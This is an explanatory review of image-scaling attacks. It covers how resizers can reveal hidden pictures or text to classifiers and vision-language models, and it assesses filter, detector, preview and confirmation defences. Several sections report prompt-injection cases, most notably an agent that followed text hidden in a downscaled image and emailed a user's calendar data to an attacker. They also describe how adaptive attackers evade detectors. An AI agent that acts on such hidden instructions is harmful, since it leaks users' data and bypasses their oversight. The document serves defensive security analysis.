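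The median filter sorts the neighbouring values and takes the middle one. The neighbourhood is twice as wide and twice as high as the scaling ratio, so at a ratio of 4 it contains 64 pixels. A few extreme values hardly affect the median, so an attacker who wants a very different value must change about half of the pixels. The random filter is quicker because it picks one neighbour at random.

The researchers tested the filters on the manipulated pictures that had worked against OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow's nearest-neighbour scaling. Both filters blocked all of them. The next table shows how often VGG19's prediction matched its prediction for the untouched picture, with ranges across the libraries and scaling methods.

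| Filter | Manipulated pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 99.6–100% | 98.9–99.6% |
| Random | 88.1–97.7% | 89.1–98.0% |

The median filter barely reduces accuracy, while the random filter changes the answer for 2 to 11 per cent of ordinary pictures.

An adaptive attacker can also try to alter the neighbouring pixels so that the repaired pixel keeps the value the attacker wants. The median filter largely withstood this until the attacker could change about 40 per cent of the pixels in each neighbourhood, and the random filter withstood even more. Changing just 20 per cent left clear traces of the target in the picture. Viewers in another test noticed the manipulation in the vast majority of cases. In the few cases where they named only the source, the picture was often so distorted that they had trouble recognising anything in it.

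### Small changes aimed at the model

Quiring and colleagues claimed that their defence "prevents all possible attack variants", but they were more cautious in an appendix. They could calculate how much an attacker would have to change for a particular pair of pictures, but could not derive a general limit. They wrote that the necessary changes are large when the neighbourhood's median is far from the value the attacker wants, as it usually is when the two pictures show different things.

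A median filter is a strong defence against large changes in brightness but a weak one against small changes. Suppose the brightness values in a neighbourhood of pixels are spread evenly between 90 and 110, so that the median is 100. To raise the median to 200, an attacker has to change about half of the pixels by roughly 100 levels each, which anyone would see. To raise it to 102, the attacker only has to change the tenth of the pixels that lie between 100 and 102, by no more than two levels each.

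A change too small to turn a sheep into a wolf can still make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) combined image-scaling attacks with adversarial examples, using the resizer to hide a small change of this kind instead of a whole second picture. Their attacker could see only the model's final answer and had to find the change through thousands of queries.

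The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 672 × 672 pixels, OpenCV's bilinear scaling at a ratio of 3, and the classifier ResNet-50. The table shows how often one of the two attack methods caused a wrong answer while keeping visible change within a fixed limit, adjusted for picture size. The other method produced a similar pattern.

| Target of the attack | After 10,000 queries | After 20,000 queries |
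|---|---|---|
| The model alone, with no resizing | 33% | 53% |
| Resizer and model, no defence | 74% | 90% |
| Resizer and model, median filter | 39% | 67% |

A weak resizer made the model much easier to fool, especially with larger pictures. On a set of face photographs, with 20,000 queries and a different limit, attacks succeeded 18 per cent of the time against the model alone, 86 per cent at a downscaling ratio of 3 and 100 per cent at a ratio of 5.

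Gao and colleagues tested five defences and concluded that four were ineffective. These were the median filter and three detectors that Kim and colleagues published in 2021, which look for signs of a hidden picture. The disturbances were too small to leave those signs, so the detectors could not distinguish the altered pictures from ordinary ones.

The median filter reduced the attacker's advantage from targeting the resizer but did not remove it, so "ineffective" is too strong a word. After 20,000 queries, this advantage over attacking the model alone was 37 percentage points without the filter and 14 with it. After 10,000 queries, the filter reduced it from 41 points to 6.

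The random filter did remove it, and Gao and colleagues could not get around the filter even in a test where the attacker had full knowledge of the model. They explain that if each neighbour is equally likely to be chosen, the resizer on average gives all of them the same weight, as area scaling does, so no pixel is more useful to an attacker than any other. They recommend that developers use scaling methods that are robust by design instead of adding a filter to a weak one. Attacks on the model itself would still succeed 53 per cent of the time, which no resizer can fix.

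Both groups' findings can be correct because they tested different attacks. Quiring and colleagues' filters stop an attacker from substituting an arbitrary picture, an attack that requires only one submission and no access to the model. Gao and colleagues' attack needs thousands of queries for each picture, which a service could notice or limit. But the claim that the filters prevent all variants holds only if an attack must produce a recognisably different picture.

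Gao and colleagues also tested the combined attack on Tencent's commercial image analysis service, using 100 pictures and 3,000 queries for each. Exploiting the resizer raised the success rate from 22 to 52 per cent. Tencent was one of the companies that had told Xiao and colleagues they were fixing the problem, though the two groups may not have tested the same product.

### Detecting manipulated pictures

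Methods that prevent an attack don't show whether one has taken place. A company that discovers manipulated pictures in its training data would want to know who supplied them, and someone who publishes a dataset can't control how others will resize it. Quiring's 2023 study compared detection methods for such cases.

One group of detection methods looks for regularly spaced changes. If the resizer reduces 896 pixels to 224, an attacker has to alter pixels at intervals of four, so the alterations repeat 224 times across the picture. This produces peaks at 224 cycles and its multiples in the picture's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly each repeating pattern is present. The defender knows the output size and can calculate where the peaks would be. Kim and colleagues' earlier detector counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum. It did no better than guessing in this study, because ordinary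 objects such as a car's radiator grille also produce peaks.

The other group of methods compares two versions of the picture. A detector can shrink the picture, enlarge it again and check whether it still resembles the original. If the original shows a sheep and the result shows a wolf, the difference is easy to measure. The detector can also repair the picture with the median filter and check how much it changed.

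The study used 585 manipulated pictures for each of seven combinations of library and scaling method, along with 585 ordinary ones. It adjusted the detectors on half of each set and tested them on the other half. The table shows the average accuracy of the best methods. In the "small patch" test, the attacker's only change was a small black square covering less than half a per cent of the shrunken picture. Such a mark can trigger a backdoor, a hidden rule that a model learns from manipulated training data.

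| Detection method | Whole picture replaced | Small patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of peaks from their expected positions | 100% | 81.0% |
| Strength of the spectrum at the expected positions | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Comparison with a median-filtered version | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Comparison of patches, using only the pixels the resizer reads | 96.5% | 76.4% |

The test contained equal numbers of manipulated and ordinary pictures, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best method raised no false alarms, but the test included only about 290 ordinary photographs. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day for a service that receives a million pictures a day. A service would need a much larger test before using the method to reject suspicious pictures automatically.

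Small patches are harder to detect because most of the picture is genuine. Detection also depends on the patch's pattern. The best method was 90 per cent accurate when the patch was a black square, but 79 per cent accurate when it was a multicoloured one.

The ranking changed when the attacker knew about the detector. An attacker could reduce the detector's accuracy on whole-picture attacks from 99.9 to 63 per cent by weakening the frequencies it examined, but the pictures lost contrast and the attack succeeded only 84 per cent of the time. Adding false peaks to mislead the distance method reduced that method's accuracy to 62 per cent, while the attack still succeeded 99 per cent of the time. With small patches, the attacker could evade both methods with little loss of attack success.

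The study concludes that methods based on comparing pictures withstand such an attacker, at least when the whole picture changes. It supports this mainly by argument rather than a new experiment. Enlarging a picture uses every pixel several times, so an attacker can't hide a change, and the median filter had withstood attack in the 2020 tests. This is convincing when the attacker wants to substitute a different picture. It doesn't cover the small disturbances that got past the median filter in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which the study left out because they depend on the model under attack.

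Quiring recommends using both groups of methods together, in addition to prevention. This is sensible because a service that already uses area scaling loses little when a detector misses a substituted picture.

### What smoothing costs

A robust resizer has to use every source pixel, which takes time. Nearest-neighbour scaling reads 50,176 source pixels to produce a 224 × 224 pixel picture, whatever the size of the original. Area scaling reads 16 times as many at a ratio of 4 and 64 times as many at a ratio of 8. The median filter's work also grows with the square of the ratio, but the random filter's does not.

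Quiring and colleagues timed these methods on 2,000 pictures. Area scaling and both filters were clearly slower than nearest-neighbour scaling, but they were still almost ten times as fast as a single pass through VGG19. The delay is therefore minor for any system that runs a large neural network on each picture. It matters more on a small device that processes video in real time, or for a company that prepares billions of training pictures.

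How long high-quality resizing takes depends largely on how well the software is written. Pillow's developers report that ImageMagick, an image-processing program that widens its kernels correctly, took about 20 times as long as another library, Skia, for resizing of similar quality. They also roughly doubled the speed of their own high-quality method when they made it standard for bilinear and bicubic scaling. In the release notes, they nevertheless suggested that users who had been content with the old quality could switch to nearest neighbour for a "huge improvement in performance". Anyone who followed that advice for a classifier's input chose the method most exposed to scaling attacks.

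Smoothing also reduces contrast in fine detail. If a black vertical line one pixel wide sits on a white background with a brightness of 255, area scaling turns it light grey, with a brightness of 191 at a ratio of 4 and 223 at a ratio of 8. A model may overlook such a faint line or fail to read small print made of them. Nearest-neighbour scaling keeps the line fully black if it falls on a copied column, but at a ratio of 4 the line has a three in four chance of disappearing completely. For text and diagrams, a faint line is usually better than a missing one, but sending the model a larger picture is better than either.

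Quiring and colleagues warn that weighting pixels equally may blur structures that a model needs to recognise objects. They measured the side effects of their own filters on ordinary pictures but give no such figure for area scaling. Where blur is a concern, Pillow's bicubic method is a reasonable compromise because it uses every pixel but gives more weight to those near the centre.

For a system already in use, the biggest drawback of changing the scaling method may be incompatibility. Gao and colleagues note that the change can mean replacing a software library, accepting lower accuracy or even retraining the model, because the model learned from pictures shrunk in a particular way. Operators therefore tend to prefer filters that they can add in front of the existing resizer. A developer about to train a new model can avoid the problem by choosing area scaling or a widening kernel from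 the start.

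## Downscaling in vision-language models and agents

An image classifier given the wrong picture returns a wrong label, but a vision-language model can do more damage because it reads text in pictures and may treat it as an instruction. If the model is part of an agent, a system that lets it use tools such as email or a web browser, following the instruction can have effects outside the conversation.

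The attacker no longer has to tailor the hidden picture to what a particular classifier has learned, because any model that reads well can read the words in it. But the attack now also depends on the model treating the words as a command rather than as part of the scene, and on the surrounding software letting the model act. Studies that count only how often models read hidden text therefore provide little evidence about harm.

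Current models accept much larger images than older classifiers did, but the security firm Trail of Bits notes that the systems around the models may still impose limits that require downscaling.

### The Trail of Bits demonstration

In August 2025, Trail of Bits hid instructions in large images, and several commercial products followed them after the images were downscaled. The affected Google products were Gemini CLI, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Vertex AI Studio, a site for testing models. The attack also worked on Genspark, another company's AI service.

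In the most serious case, a user gave Gemini CLI a harmless-looking picture. The program was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, through an MCP server, which gives a model access to tools through a common protocol. When the software shrank the picture, hidden text appeared. The model followed it and used Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The program showed no preview and did not ask for confirmation.

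Gemini CLI normally requires users to confirm tool calls. Its "trust" setting skips confirmation for every tool on a given server. According to Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI*, the setting is off by default, but Zapier's default configuration turned it on. Anyone who used that configuration gave up the check, perhaps without realising it.

Vertex AI Studio had a different weakness. It displayed the full-size picture but sent the model a smaller one, so a careful user who checked the screen would have been falsely reassured.

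Trail of Bits showed that the attack could work on real products but reported no success rates, so its reliability is unclear. It recommended that developers avoid downscaling and limit the size of uploads instead. If a system has to transform a picture, it should show the user the version the model receives, even in command-line tools. Trail of Bits considered the strongest defense to be designing agents so that text in a picture can't trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

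Neither Trail of Bits nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* reported a reply or a fix from Google or Genspark, and it is unclear whether the products have changed. Google does have general defences against prompt injection, including notices that tell users when Gemini has blocked malicious instructions in a file (Google, 2025). It also surrounds outside content with reminders to the model to ignore any instructions in it. These defences could help wherever an instruction comes from, but they don't correct the mismatch between the full-size and downscaled versions of a picture. Google announced the notices two months before the demonstration but may not have introduced them in every product that Trail of Bits tested.

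### Chameleon's success rates

In *Chameleon* (December 2025), Zeeshan and Satti tried to measure how often such attacks succeed. Their attack repeatedly adjusts the image based on the model's answers, whereas earlier, static attacks prepared it once. According to the abstract, Chameleon succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1 per cent for static attacks.

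The rest of the paper doesn't support this comparison, because its tables give no results for static attacks. They give success rates of 87 and 91 per cent for two versions of Chameleon, with 100 trials each. The test set contained only 20 pictures, so each appeared in about five trials on average, and an unusually easy picture could count several times.

The paper also defines success loosely. Its success rates are identical to the rates it reports separately for "unintended classifications or responses", but strong noise can change a model's answer without conveying any instruction. Success also barely depended on the scaling method, ranging from 86 to 92 per cent across nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. Zeeshan and Satti interpret this as near-complete transferability. But the three methods weight different pixels, so a picture that works equally well with all of them may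 not depend on scaling at all. Giving the model the same pictures without shrinking them would have shown whether the attack does.

The changes may also have been noticeable. Zeeshan and Satti call them imperceptible but report no test with human viewers. The average distances they report correspond to a typical difference of about 18 to 22 brightness levels, while Quiring and colleagues accepted about 14 as a close match. Chameleon covers only one model and is weak evidence about how often scaling attacks work.

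### Can a company keep its resizing rule secret?

An attacker who hides a picture in specific pixels has to know how the software will shrink the image. Even if a company keeps this secret, testing its product can reveal it. Trail of Bits sent test patterns to each product and examined how they came out. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a model's answers to a simple counting task also reveal details of its preprocessing.

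The researchers asked models to count the cells in a coloured grid. A model divides the picture into patches, and when the cell edges line up with the patch edges, every patch contains a single colour. The model then loses its best evidence of where one cell ends and the next begins, so its accuracy drops sharply. The drops recur at regular cell sizes, and their spacing gives the patch size, which was 14 pixels for Claude 3.7 and 16 for GPT-4.1-mini. With further tests, the researchers inferred that GPT-4o resized every picture to 512 × 512 pixels in its low-detail mode.

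The full test took about 48,000 queries per configuration, but about 8,000 were enough to show the pattern and cost roughly $10 to $50. Hu and colleagues note that the method may fail if a service crops images according to their content or varies the resizing at random.

They then measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. They used other models to compute small changes to 1,000 photographs, then tested whether the changes made GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 name a chosen wrong subject. Knowing the preprocessing raised the success rate from 78.5 to 86.5 per cent on GPT-4o and from 13.5 to 18.5 per cent on Claude. These were ordinary adversarial examples, which can work to some extent even if the attacker guesses the resizing wrongly. The knowledge should matter more for a hidden picture, which usually fails to appear under a different scaling rule.

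Some of this information was already public. Anthropic publishes code that computes the exact size to which Claude resizes a picture, and OpenAI publishes its size rules. The companies' documentation describes blocks that are 28 pixels wide for Claude and 32 for GPT-4.1-mini. The inferred patches are half as wide, which would make sense if the models merge four patches into one token.

Publishing the preprocessing rule is better than keeping it secret, because secrecy delays an attacker by only a few dollars' worth of queries and prevents honest developers from building an accurate preview or placing coordinates correctly. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting suspicious series of queries and varying the preprocessing at random. Random variation would make finely tuned images less reliable, but a preview would then have to show the version the service actually produced, not one computed separately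 from the published rule.

### Instructions that appear at 64 × 64 pixels

The most detailed measurements come from *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers used an image generator to blend short commands into busy scenes such as coral reefs and piles of clothing. They combined 30 commands with ten scenes to make 300 pictures, each 512 × 512 pixels, and fixed the set before querying any of the tested models.

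The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash to describe each picture and any text in it, once at full size and once after the researchers had shrunk it themselves. Gemini 3 Pro read only the descriptions and judged whether they contained the hidden command. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model missed the command at full size and found it in the smaller version.

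| Size after shrinking | Scaling ratio | Average success | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% | 54.33–62.67% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% | 7.0–30.7% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% | At most 10.7% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% | At most 10.7% |

Even without the researchers' additional training, an existing generator that embeds patterns in scenes reached 41.08 per cent at 64 × 64. But the effect largely disappeared when images were reduced only moderately. Some of the remaining 5 to 7 per cent may be chance, because a model can miss faint text in one answer and mention it in the next, given the same picture.

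Zhao and colleagues describe the reduction from 512 pixels to 64 × 64 as a stress test. It is far more severe than any reduction OpenAI or Anthropic documents for pictures of that size. OpenAI's low-detail setting on recent models fits pictures within 512 × 512 pixels, and Anthropic doesn't shrink pictures that small. Much larger pictures can be shrunk by a similar ratio. Anthropic accepts pictures of up to 8,000 × 8,000 pixels, and by its published rule a standard Claude model would receive the largest at 1092 × 1092, a scaling ratio of 7.3. The study used only 512-pixel originals, so it can't show whether the effect depends on the ratio or on how few pixels remain.

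The test also doesn't show that people would miss the hidden words. "Not recovered at full size" means that a model failed to mention them, and the researchers say they make no claim about human vision.

### What the agents did

Zhao and colleagues then put the pictures on a web page and had two models operate the page as agents. The page had ordinary controls and ten elements that represented an attacker's targets. Clicking one of these elements, or typing text related to the hidden command, counted as acting on the attack.

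| Result | Gemini 3 Flash, baseline | Gemini 3 Flash, attack | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stated the hidden command | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| Agent acted on the attack | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

With 300 pictures, harmful actions increased by five cases for Gemini and six for GPT-4o, which could easily be due to chance. The baseline also probably doesn't represent harmless pictures, since Gemini's output included a hidden command in more than a third of those runs.

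The agents' task makes the figures even harder to interpret. The researchers told the agents to inspect the picture for "a hidden textual cue", identify the hidden text and use the page's controls. An agent doing an ordinary task has no reason to search a photograph for hidden text, so it might notice less of it. But an agent that noticed the text by accident would not know it was in a test about hidden text.

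Shrinking may have contributed little here. The page displayed the picture at its full 512 × 512 pixels in a 1920 × 1080 window. Under OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o at high detail, a screenshot of that window shrinks to 1365 × 768, leaving the picture about 364 pixels wide. In the main test, success was already below 6 per cent at 336 pixels. Gemini's results also support this explanation. In the main test, Gemini found the command at full size in fewer than 46 per cent of the pictures, yet as an agent it stated the command in 68 per cent of runs. The instruction to look for hidden text is a likelier cause than resizing.

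The 4 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to deployed agents, which could be higher or lower. Gemini stated the hidden command about 17 times as often as it acted on the attack, which shows that a model that can read a hidden command often does not act on it.

### Aliasing or coarse letters?

If the commands in the November 2026 study had appeared through aliasing, like the hidden pictures that Quiring and colleagues analysed, area scaling should have suppressed them.

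In a separate test on 100 pictures with the open model Qwen2.5-VL, area scaling barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 68 per cent without a defence to 67 per cent. A median filter and a slight blur also gave 67 per cent, hiding random parts of the picture gave 68, and JPEG compression followed by area scaling gave 69. The median filter and the blur covered only a few pixels at a time, so their failure proves little when the picture is about to shrink by a factor of eight, but the result for area scaling is more informative.

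It suggests that the letters are coarse structures that a correct resizer is supposed to keep. Suppose the pixels inside a letter are on average 30 brightness levels darker than their surroundings, but the scene's texture makes individual pixels vary by about 60 levels either way. At full size, the texture hides the letter. Shrinking by a factor of 8 averages 64 pixels into one. If the pixels vary independently, the variation falls to 60/√64 = 7.5 levels, while the 30-level difference remains and becomes easy to see. At a ratio of 2.3, each new pixel averages only about five old ones, so the texture still varies by 26 levels and hides the letter.

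This toy calculation matches the sharp decline in the resolution test, although real textures fade more slowly because they vary less independently. Zhao and colleagues relate their work to hybrid images, which look like one thing up close and another from far away. By the same reasoning, a person might see the hidden words by stepping back or looking at a thumbnail.

No resizer can remove such coarse letters without also removing genuine large features, like the lettering on a shop sign. Trail of Bits advises that looking for the least vulnerable scaling algorithm is not a robust approach. That is right for coarse letters but too dismissive for instructions hidden in individual pixels, because area scaling and widening kernels worked well against hidden pictures. A developer should still choose a good resizer, but it will stop only the attack that hides instructions in individual pixels.

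### Comparing the picture at several sizes

Since filtering failed, Zhao and colleagues built a detector called ScaleGuard that looks for disagreement between sizes. A model reads the picture at 512 × 512 and at three smaller sizes, each produced by three scaling methods, for a total of ten views. ScaleGuard rejects the picture if text absent at full size appears consistently in the smaller views. Ordinary small print becomes unreadable as the picture shrinks, so it shouldn't trigger an alarm.

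The researchers set the detector's thresholds on 30 attack pictures and 30 matched clean ones, then tested it on other pictures. In a second test, they gave the attacker access to the detector and one round of retraining on pictures that had evaded it.

| Attacker | Attack pictures | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard | Clean pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% | 0 of 70 |
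| After one round of adaptation | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 0 of 40 |

In both tests, ScaleGuard stopped about six in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It rejected 40 per cent of all the unadapted attack pictures and 27.5 per cent of all those adapted to evade it. The adapted pictures were also less successful without the detector, perhaps because evading it makes the text harder to read. But the two tests used different sets of scenes, and a determined attacker would keep adapting the pictures after one round.

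The detector raised no false alarms on 70 clean pictures, which is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the true rate could still be about 4 per cent. That rate would make the detector a nuisance in a service that handles ordinary photographs. The clean pictures also matched the attack scenes, so they don't represent the mix of receipts, screenshots and street signs that people upload.

The success rates depend heavily on how strictly the judge reads the answers. The main figures include partial recovery of the command. When a second judge required an exact match, success fell from 15.7 to 5.7 per cent for the unaware attacker and from 17.5 to 7.5 per cent for the adaptive one. The adaptive attacker's successes fell from seven to three, and the adaptive result is not statistically significant.

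Ten readings per picture would also add computation and delay, which the study did not measure. Because ScaleGuard requires hidden text to appear consistently, it may miss a picture tuned to a single scaling method and size, as in the Trail of Bits attack. Zhao and colleagues did not test such pictures. Combining the detector with a robust resizer could protect against both these pictures and ones whose hidden text appears consistently.

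### Previews, size limits and confirmation

The most direct remedy is to reject oversized images instead of shrinking them, because scaling attacks depend on resizing. By default, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps an image's original dimensions unless one side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches. The largest square image it accepts at original size is 5,536 pixels wide. Anthropic rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use and browser-use tools. Both companies describe these behaviors as ways to preserve detail and coordinates, not as security measures, but they also reduce the opportunity for scaling attacks.

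The protection depends on the settings. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000 × 6000 picture that GPT-5.6 rejects at original detail but accepts at high detail, where the 2,500-patch limit shrinks it to 1600 × 1600, a ratio of 3.75. Larger pictures also cost more. On Claude Opus 5.5, a thousand 1000 × 1000 pixel pictures cost about $5, while a thousand 4K pictures cost about $19 even after shrinking to the model's limit.

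A size limit can also move the vulnerable resizing step from the service to the application. If a phone photograph exceeds the limit, the application has to shrink it before sending it, as Anthropic advises developers to do. If the application uses a library whose default kernel is too narrow, the hidden picture appears during that resize. The resulting picture is within the limit, so the service's size check does not reject it.

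A preview helps if it shows the image after all resizing, including any done by the application. It would have exposed the calendar attack to anyone who looked, and it works equally well for pixel-level tricks and coarse letters. It is useless when an agent opens dozens of web pages on its own, because nobody is looking at the images. Even an attentive user may not recognise a few faint words as an instruction.

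Consistency checks are attractive for unattended agents because they need no human attention. But on the evidence so far, they are best used as an additional defense that sends suspicious images to a person or blocks access to sensitive tools.

As with voice assistants, requiring user confirmation limits what the model can do whatever input it receives, including visible instructions, to which models also remain vulnerable. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), no single defence brought the success rate of instructions in images close to zero on all three models tested. If an agent must ask before sending calendar data to a new address, its user has a chance to stop the attack even when every check on the image has failed.

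For agents with access to private data or irreversible actions, confirmation should therefore come first, and an outside service's default configuration should not be able to switch it off. Confirmation doesn't protect users from a false summary, because the model can write one without calling a tool. People who receive too many requests may approve them without reading, so agents should ask only before consequential actions and show exactly what they will send and to whom. The approval mechanism also needs testing, since Trail of Bits has bypassed human approval for system commands in three agent platforms.

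## Different images that reach the model as identical data

Shrinking a picture can produce something that people did not see at full size, as in a scaling attack, but it can also remove something they did see. Suppose a resizer replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average. The pairs (100, 100) and (50, 150) both become 100, although at full size the first is flat grey and the second is a dark pixel beside a light one. The model receives only the average, so no later component can recover the original pair.

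Every downscaler turns some different images into the same output, because there are fewer possible small images than large ones. A row of four 8-bit pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, has 256⁴ possible versions, or about 4.3 billion. A row of two has only 256², or 65,536, so each short row corresponds on average to 65,536 long ones. This merging can help a defender. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2023) found that a single preprocessing step made attacks based on repeated queries up to seven times less effective.

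Many images that reach the model as identical data differ only by faint noise, but some differ in meaning. *Explorable Super Resolution* (Bahat and Michaeli, 2019) presents software for exploring the sharp images that all shrink to the same blurry one. In one example, the middle digit of a car's licence plate was a 1, but a standard enhancement program made it look like a 0. The software could be used to produce versions showing 0, 1 or 8, each with only minor flaws, so the small image could not be used to determine which digit was on the plate.

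### Why exact matches are hard to build

If K is the resizer, written as a matrix, and x is the list of brightness values in a picture, then a difference D disappears whenever KD = 0, because

K(x + D) = Kx + KD = Kx

In the averaging example, D is (−50, 50). Every downscaler has such differences, because the system KD = 0 has fewer equations than unknowns. But an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a difference with fractional values has to be rounded, and after rounding it usually no longer cancels exactly.

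Cakiroglu and colleagues tried this with 72 rounded patterns in their September 2026 paper. None produced an exact match, and about 1 per cent of the 602,112 values in the shrunken pictures still differed. A model might well ignore such small differences, but that would be hard to prove, because any difference is enough for some program to tell the inputs apart.

Whole-number arithmetic in a resizer makes it possible to construct two different images that produce identical resized data. Many image libraries store the weights of a resizing filter as whole numbers, for example 36,864 parts in 65,536 instead of 0.5625. Each output value is therefore an exact sum of whole numbers before the final rounding. If the pixel differences between two images are whole numbers that add exactly zero to every sum, both images have the same sums, which round to the same values.

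The same arithmetic explains why some resizers resist the method. Suppose an output pixel depends on two source pixels. If their weights are equal, raising one pixel by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged. If the weights are 30,001 and 35,535, which have no common factor, the smallest changes that cancel exactly are 35,535 levels in one pixel and 30,001 in the other. An 8-bit pixel can change by at most 255 levels.

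Real filters combine more pixels, but whether a different image can produce the same resized result still depends on how large the pixel changes must be. For bicubic scaling at a ratio of 2, a pattern that changes no pixel by more than 3 levels is enough. At a ratio of 1.5, away from the picture's edges, the largest change would have to be about 28 billion levels.

### What the certificate proves

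Cakiroglu and colleagues built pairs of pictures with different correct answers to the same question. One picture might contain two horizontal bands and the other three, with enough contrast for a person to count them. They then computed a cryptographic fingerprint of everything the preprocessing software produced for each picture, including the array's shape and any metadata. They called a pair certified if the two fingerprints matched.

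Given identical data and the same question, a model accepts a proposed answer with the same probability p for both pictures. That answer is right for one picture and wrong for the other, so the model's average accuracy on the pair is

½ · [p + (1 − p)] = ½

If a tenth of the pairs in a test were certified, no model, however capable, could score above 95 per cent on it.

The proof assumes that the fingerprint covers everything the model receives about the picture, so it fails if a second, high-resolution copy reaches the model by another path. Some models do process more than one version. InternVL3 by default splits a picture into at most 12 tiles and adds a thumbnail, according to *VisualOverload* (2025), a benchmark of crowded scenes. For such a model, a pair has to match in both the tiles and the thumbnail. The certificate also applies only to the exact pixels the software receives, so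 JPEG compression on the way invalidates it unless someone checks the pair again.

The researchers tested the method on three models, including one that uses nine tiles and a thumbnail.

| Model | Pairs that matched exactly | Difference in the model's output score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15 of 15 | Zero on all 8 pairs scored |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 of 10 | Zero on all 10 pairs |
| VisualPRM-8B (tiles and thumbnail) | 20 of 20 | Not available, because the model returned invalid scores |

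None of the 147 control attempts produced a match. Some controls used patterns of the same size and in the same place that did not cancel. The researchers scored 18 of these, and in every one the model's output differed between the two pictures. Identical data should give identical scores, so the 18 zeros in the table mainly confirm that the researchers had not overlooked another path to the model.

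### Audits that need only the resize configuration

Whether two different images can resize to identical data depends on the filter, the original size and the new size. An auditor can therefore check a resizer without running the model or having its weights. Cakiroglu and colleagues audited 20 bicubic configurations based on released models. They could build such pairs in 17, all with whole-number scaling ratios of 2, 3, 4 or 6. In the other three, with ratios of 1.5 or 2.5, they proved that their construction was impossible. Four of the 20 used image sizes that differ from the software's default behaviour, so those results do not apply to the default.

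The proofs show impossibility only for differences that would cancel before rounding, and at 2.5 only for patterns that make the same changes in every affected row. Two pictures can also become identical through rounding alone, as when values of 100.2 and 100.4 both become 100. Whether that happens depends on the particular picture, and the audit does not rule it out.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a model can use the detail. If two inputs differ by a few brightness levels in a few places, the proof no longer applies, but the difference may still be too small for any real model to count the bands correctly.

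Outsiders would struggle to audit the main commercial services. Anthropic and OpenAI publish size rules that don't name the resizing filter. Google describes the detail setting for Gemini 3 models as an approximate number of tokens, 1,120 per image by default. The companies could easily run the audit, and naming the filter would let their customers run it too.

### Averaging does not prevent collisions

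Area scaling resists hidden pictures. At whole-number ratios, it is the same as Pillow's box filter, one of four filters that Cakiroglu and colleagues audited. The table shows where they could build different images with exactly matching outputs.

| Filter | Ratio 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.01 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Not settled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bilinear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
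| Bicubic | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lanczos | No | No | No | No | Not settled | Yes | Yes |

The box filter allowed collisions at every ratio for which the researchers could reproduce its arithmetic. It protects best against unseen content because its equal weights prevent a few pixels from dominating the result. But it is among the worst filters at preventing exact collisions, because equal weights are the easiest to cancel. Darkening one pixel in a block exactly offsets brightening another by the same amount.

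None of the four filters prevented collisions at every ratio. Changing the ratio from 3 to 3.01 stopped the construction from working for bicubic scaling but not for bilinear or box. Switching to Lanczos would help at low ratios, but an attacker who chooses the image size can often choose the ratio too.

Area scaling is still worth using despite these collisions. An attacker who hides a picture can make the model process instructions that nobody saw, while a collision only withholds detail from the model. Any filter also loses fine detail when it shrinks a picture enough. Sending the picture at its original size, where the model accepts it, prevents both problems. If the picture has to shrink, the developer should choose a filter that guards against hidden content and deal with missing detail separately, for instance by sending enlarged sections.

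### More reasoning or more pixels

A model can't improve its average accuracy on a certified pair by checking its answer or thinking for longer, as developers often have it do when it gets a visual question wrong. Cakiroglu and colleagues proved that this accuracy stays at one half even if the model rereads the question, re-examines the same data, writes any number of critiques or takes a vote among them. Only a step that brings in new information from the original picture can raise it.

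A higher-resolution crop can give the model the missing detail if it covers the right part of the image. In a test on 80 certified pairs, Qwen2.5-VL received a crop of the central half of each picture. Its answers improved on 13 pairs, got worse on 7 and did not change on 60. The crop covered the same region whatever the question, so a system that chose the region to suit the question might do better.

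On 1,280 ordinary test items, the central crop lowered the probability of a correct verdict by 2.1 percentage points compared with a similar critique that used no crop. Choosing the best of ten crops with hindsight raised it by 3.5 points. But the critique prompt had already lowered it by 7 points, so even with the best crop, the model was less accurate than in its initial verdict, before the critique.

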